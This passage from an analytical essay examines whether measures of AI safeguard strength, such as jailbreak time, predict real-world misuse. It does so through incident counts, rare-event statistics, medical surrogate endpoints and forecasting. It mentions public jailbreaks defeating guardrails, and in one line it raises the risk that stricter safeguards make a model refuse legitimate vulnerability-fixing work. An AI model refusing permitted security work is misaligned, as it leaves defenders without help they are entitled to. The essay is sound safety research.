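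Companies also fail to find some cases of misuse and don't publish others. If a company detects 10% of 200 cases one year and 30% of 100 cases the next, its count rises from 20 to 30 even though the number of cases has halved.

Public databases have a similar weakness. According to *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, and passed that total before the end of 2025. These incidents include many harms besides misuse, and the count isn't adjusted for how much people use AI. For example, if use doubled in 2024, incidents per use would have fallen by 22%.

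The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they missed could also estimate how many cases of misuse go undetected. For example, if a company finds 60 cases, outside security firms find 40, and 12 are on both lists, then the company found 30% of the firms' cases. If it also found 30% of all cases, there were about 200. This works only if the two searches are independent. Both groups probably find large cases more easily, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low.

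### Too few severe events

Better records won't solve the problem of rare events. Let a model-year be one model in public use for one year, and assume one severe event per ten model-years. Ten models in use for two years make twenty model-years, with two severe events on average. The chance of none at all is

e⁻² ≈ 13.5%

so a quiet two years would be weak evidence that the models are safe.

Comparing two groups of models is harder still. Suppose one group has a severe event every ten model-years and a safer group has one every twenty. After twenty model-years each, the more dangerous group will have more events only 61% of the time, the groups will tie 21% of the time, and the safer group will have more events 18% of the time. To detect this twofold difference in 80% of studies, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 450 model-years of data from each group, with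 roughly 70 severe events in total.

Researchers therefore have to rely partly on milder events, which assumes that whatever predicts a small fraud also predicts a large one. That assumption may be reasonable within ransomware, but it hardly carries over to outbreaks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that catastrophes pose an even more basic problem, because analysts haven't thought of many of the possible events and so can't yet assign them probabilities.

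### What medicine requires of a substitute measure

Medical researchers often can't wait for enough deaths to compare treatments either, so they use surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measures that stand in for the outcome patients care about. One such measure, the suppression of frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack, failed badly. Doctors expected drugs that suppressed these beats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this on over 1,700 patients in the late 1980s. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die.

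A surrogate can fail when the treatment also affects the outcome by a route the surrogate doesn't measure. Safeguards could affect real harm in this way. A company that makes its model refuse more hacking requests raises the safeguard threshold, but the model may also refuse to help people find and fix flaws. Attackers using another model would then face weaker defences.

In 1989 the statistician Prentice proposed the standard that most later work starts from. As *Informed decision‐making* explains it, a test that looks for an effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for disability at two years, breaks the standard into four conditions. For thresholds,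 the "treatment" is a change to a model or its safeguards:

| Condition in medicine | Equivalent for a threshold | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment improves the clinical outcome | The change reduces the harm people do | Suggestive cases without a comparison group |
| The treatment improves the surrogate | The change moves the threshold | Good: AISI and others have measured large differences |
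| The surrogate and the outcome correlate | Thresholds correlate with harm | None for recorded harm |
| After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect left | The threshold accounts for the whole change in harm | Probably false, since bans can cut harm without making a jailbreak harder to find |

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a company introduces better classifiers and stricter identity checks together, and successful misuse falls by 60%. When researchers compare only periods with the same jailbreak time, misuse still falls by 40%. Jailbreak time therefore captures only a third of the effect, (60 − 40)/60. Counting the delay from bans and identity checks as well, as Clymer and colleagues propose, might capture more.

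Medical statisticians don't insist that a surrogate meet Prentice's criteria perfectly. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls his main requirement "very high, and probably unrealistic", and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A small study can also meet the final condition by chance, because even a large effect may not be statistically significant.

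The guideline describes a causal alternative with two requirements. A treatment may affect the true outcome only if it also affects the surrogate, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome well in future trials. Jailbreak time fails the first requirement if a ban reduces harm without changing jailbreak time. The second requirement is more promising because a threshold can be a useful predictor even if there are other ways to reduce harm.

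Medical researchers check this kind of prediction by pooling many trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate measure go with larger effects on the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this trial-level approach to tests of systems built on language models. For misuse, each safeguard update could count as one trial, and researchers could compare the change in jailbreak time with the change in successful misuse.

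The pooled data would also show how much jailbreak time has to rise before it predicts a fall in misuse. Suppose each doubling goes with a further 10-point fall in the misuse rate, measured as a percentage of its starting level, but predictions for a new update can be off by 15 points either way. A doubling would then be too small to predict any fall. Jailbreak time would have to rise more than about 2.8-fold (one and a half doublings) before the predicted fall exceeded the margin of error. A company could use this threshold to say in advance which improvements it expects to reduce misuse.

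A result from one setting may not hold in another. As Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a surrogate supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. Evidence about amateur fraudsters and chatbots wouldn't validate a threshold for state laboratories. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) separates assumptions about the task from assumptions about the outcome, and argues that better benchmarks can close only some of the gap between testing and use. Applied to misuse, this means a more realistic jailbreak test could measure access better, but researchers would still need data on harm.

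### The closest existing comparisons

No published study seems to correlate elicitation thresholds with recorded incidents. OpenAI's comparison of test scores with flagged ChatGPT replies comes closest, but it examines only what the model wrote. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) describe this as a general limit of benchmarks, which measure a system's immediate outputs but not the later consequences of using it.

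Other researchers compare results from one test with results from another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. Across 19 models, scores on AgentHarm, which measures whether agents comply with harmful requests, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with results on a separate jailbreak test, after adjustment for general knowledge. This is decent evidence that both tests measure harmful compliance, but it doesn't show whether compliance leads to harm.

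Correlating thresholds with incidents across only a handful of models could be misleading. In the same study, AgentHarm seemed to trade off against R-Judge, another of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weights a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in practice. A 1% failure rate means 100 bad answers a day if people send 10,000 such requests a day, and 100,000 if they send ten million. This weighting makes a score more relevant to deployment, but the score is still a forecast that someone has to compare with what happens.

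### A common scale and a common denominator

Researchers can't compare companies' cases until the companies record them in the same way. A shared severity scale could start at no known damage and rise through levels of financial loss and injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is the level Casper uses for a major terrorism event. He chose those figures because some laws on advanced AI use similar ones to define a critical incident. The people rating severity shouldn't know which threshold the model reached, because a reviewer who knows that a model is "Critical" might rate a break-in as more serious than they otherwise would.

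Companies would also have to share how much people use each model. A model with 30 cases and 300 million users has 0.1 cases per million users, while one with 10 cases and 20 million users has 0.5, which is five times the rate from a third of the cases. The number of users is an imperfect denominator because one person may send a single question a month and another may run agents all day, so the number of requests would be a useful second one.

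Stronger safeguards can make misuse rarer but more severe on average, so researchers would need to analyze the number of successful acts separately from the severity of each one. To test whether a threshold predicts severity, they would compare the distribution of severity among successful cases only, across models with different thresholds.

### Forecasts on record before release

A developer could deposit a forecast with an independent body before releasing a model. Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, target rates, sampling and decision rules before deciding on deployment. To test whether the thresholds predict real harm, developers would add the measured thresholds, the planned safeguards, and the number of successful misuse cases they expect at each severity level over the next year.

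The independent body would compare the threshold forecast with one based only on the model's popularity. If the popularity forecast is 40 cases, the threshold forecast is 15 and the true number is 20, the first is off by a factor of two and the second by a factor of 1.3. A single result like this could be luck, so the threshold forecast would have to be more accurate across many models.

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In the audit of safety benchmarks, always answering "unsafe" scored 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

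A company might also respond to an alarming forecast by adding safeguards, which would reduce the harm and make the forecast too high. It should therefore register one forecast for the planned safeguards and another for a stronger set, then score the one that matches the safeguards it actually used.

Some forecasts already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI harm events and losses from cybercrime. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covers biological risk and how much safeguards would help. A test of thresholds needs forecasts of the harm from individual models, which neither provides.

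*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, October 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may happen. In an interview about the paper, Casper said he expects the model involved to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

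This prediction bears on safeguard thresholds. If the first major event involved one of the best-protected closed models, that would count against the idea that these thresholds show where the danger lies. But "poor safeguards" needs a definition fixed in advance, such as a jailbreak time measured before the event, because any model used in an attack will look poorly protected afterwards. Even if the paper's predictions proved correct, they would be modest evidence, since they concern only the first event and attackers may use weakly protected models simply because there are so many of them.

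### Comparisons that hold the model fixed

Staggered releases offer stronger evidence about cause. When a company can't give every account a new safeguard at once, it could choose the order at random. Suppose successful misuse falls from 40 to 25 cases per million accounts in the group that gets the safeguard first, and from 42 to 38 in the group still waiting. Misuse fell by 15 cases per million with the safeguard and by 4 without it, so the safeguard's estimated effect is a reduction of 11 cases per million. If the company also measured the jailbreak time with and without the safeguard, it could compare the change in that time with the estimated reduction in misuse.

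OpenAI's gradual release of Astra doesn't give such a comparison, because the first organisations to get the model were not a random sample of users. Even if the order were random, offenders in the protected group can open an account in the other group or switch to a competitor, and either would make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

Researchers could also test the prediction when a safeguard fails. When a working jailbreak becomes public, the safeguard threshold can drop from hours to minutes overnight, while the model and most of its users stay the same. Researchers could compare misuse before the failure, during it, and after the repair. If misuse clearly rose and then fell, that would be good evidence that the threshold affects how often people misuse the model. The severity of the extra cases would show what kind of attacker the safeguard had been stopping.

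When guardrails fail, the failure shows what protection they were providing, which is otherwise nearly invisible. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that uplift becomes observable only when guardrails have failed. That is too strong, because Anthropic's classifiers allowed some of the most worrying biology work without failing.

Two things could bias the comparison. Investigators look harder after a failure becomes known, so they find more cases even if misuse stays level. Running the same detector over stored conversations from all three periods would reduce this bias. Projects that cause severe harm may also take months, so a week-long failure may lead to many new attempts but no damage within the study. Researchers would have to keep tracking the people who got through, long after the failure was repaired.

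Open-weight releases are better for testing capability thresholds. These models' safeguard thresholds are all close to zero, so safeguards can't hide the effect of capability as they did for models C and D. If capability thresholds predict harm, more capable open models should lead to more frequent or more severe harm. The outcome data would be weak, however, because no company can see how people use a downloaded model. Researchers would have to look for changes in police reports, insurance claims and investigations of break-ins, and a rise after a release could have several other causes.

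A release is easier to study when researchers can anticipate it. Casper points out that open models trail closed ones by about six months, and he expected one with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Insurers and security firms that settled their definitions and recorded attacks in the months before the release would have a baseline for judging what changed afterward.
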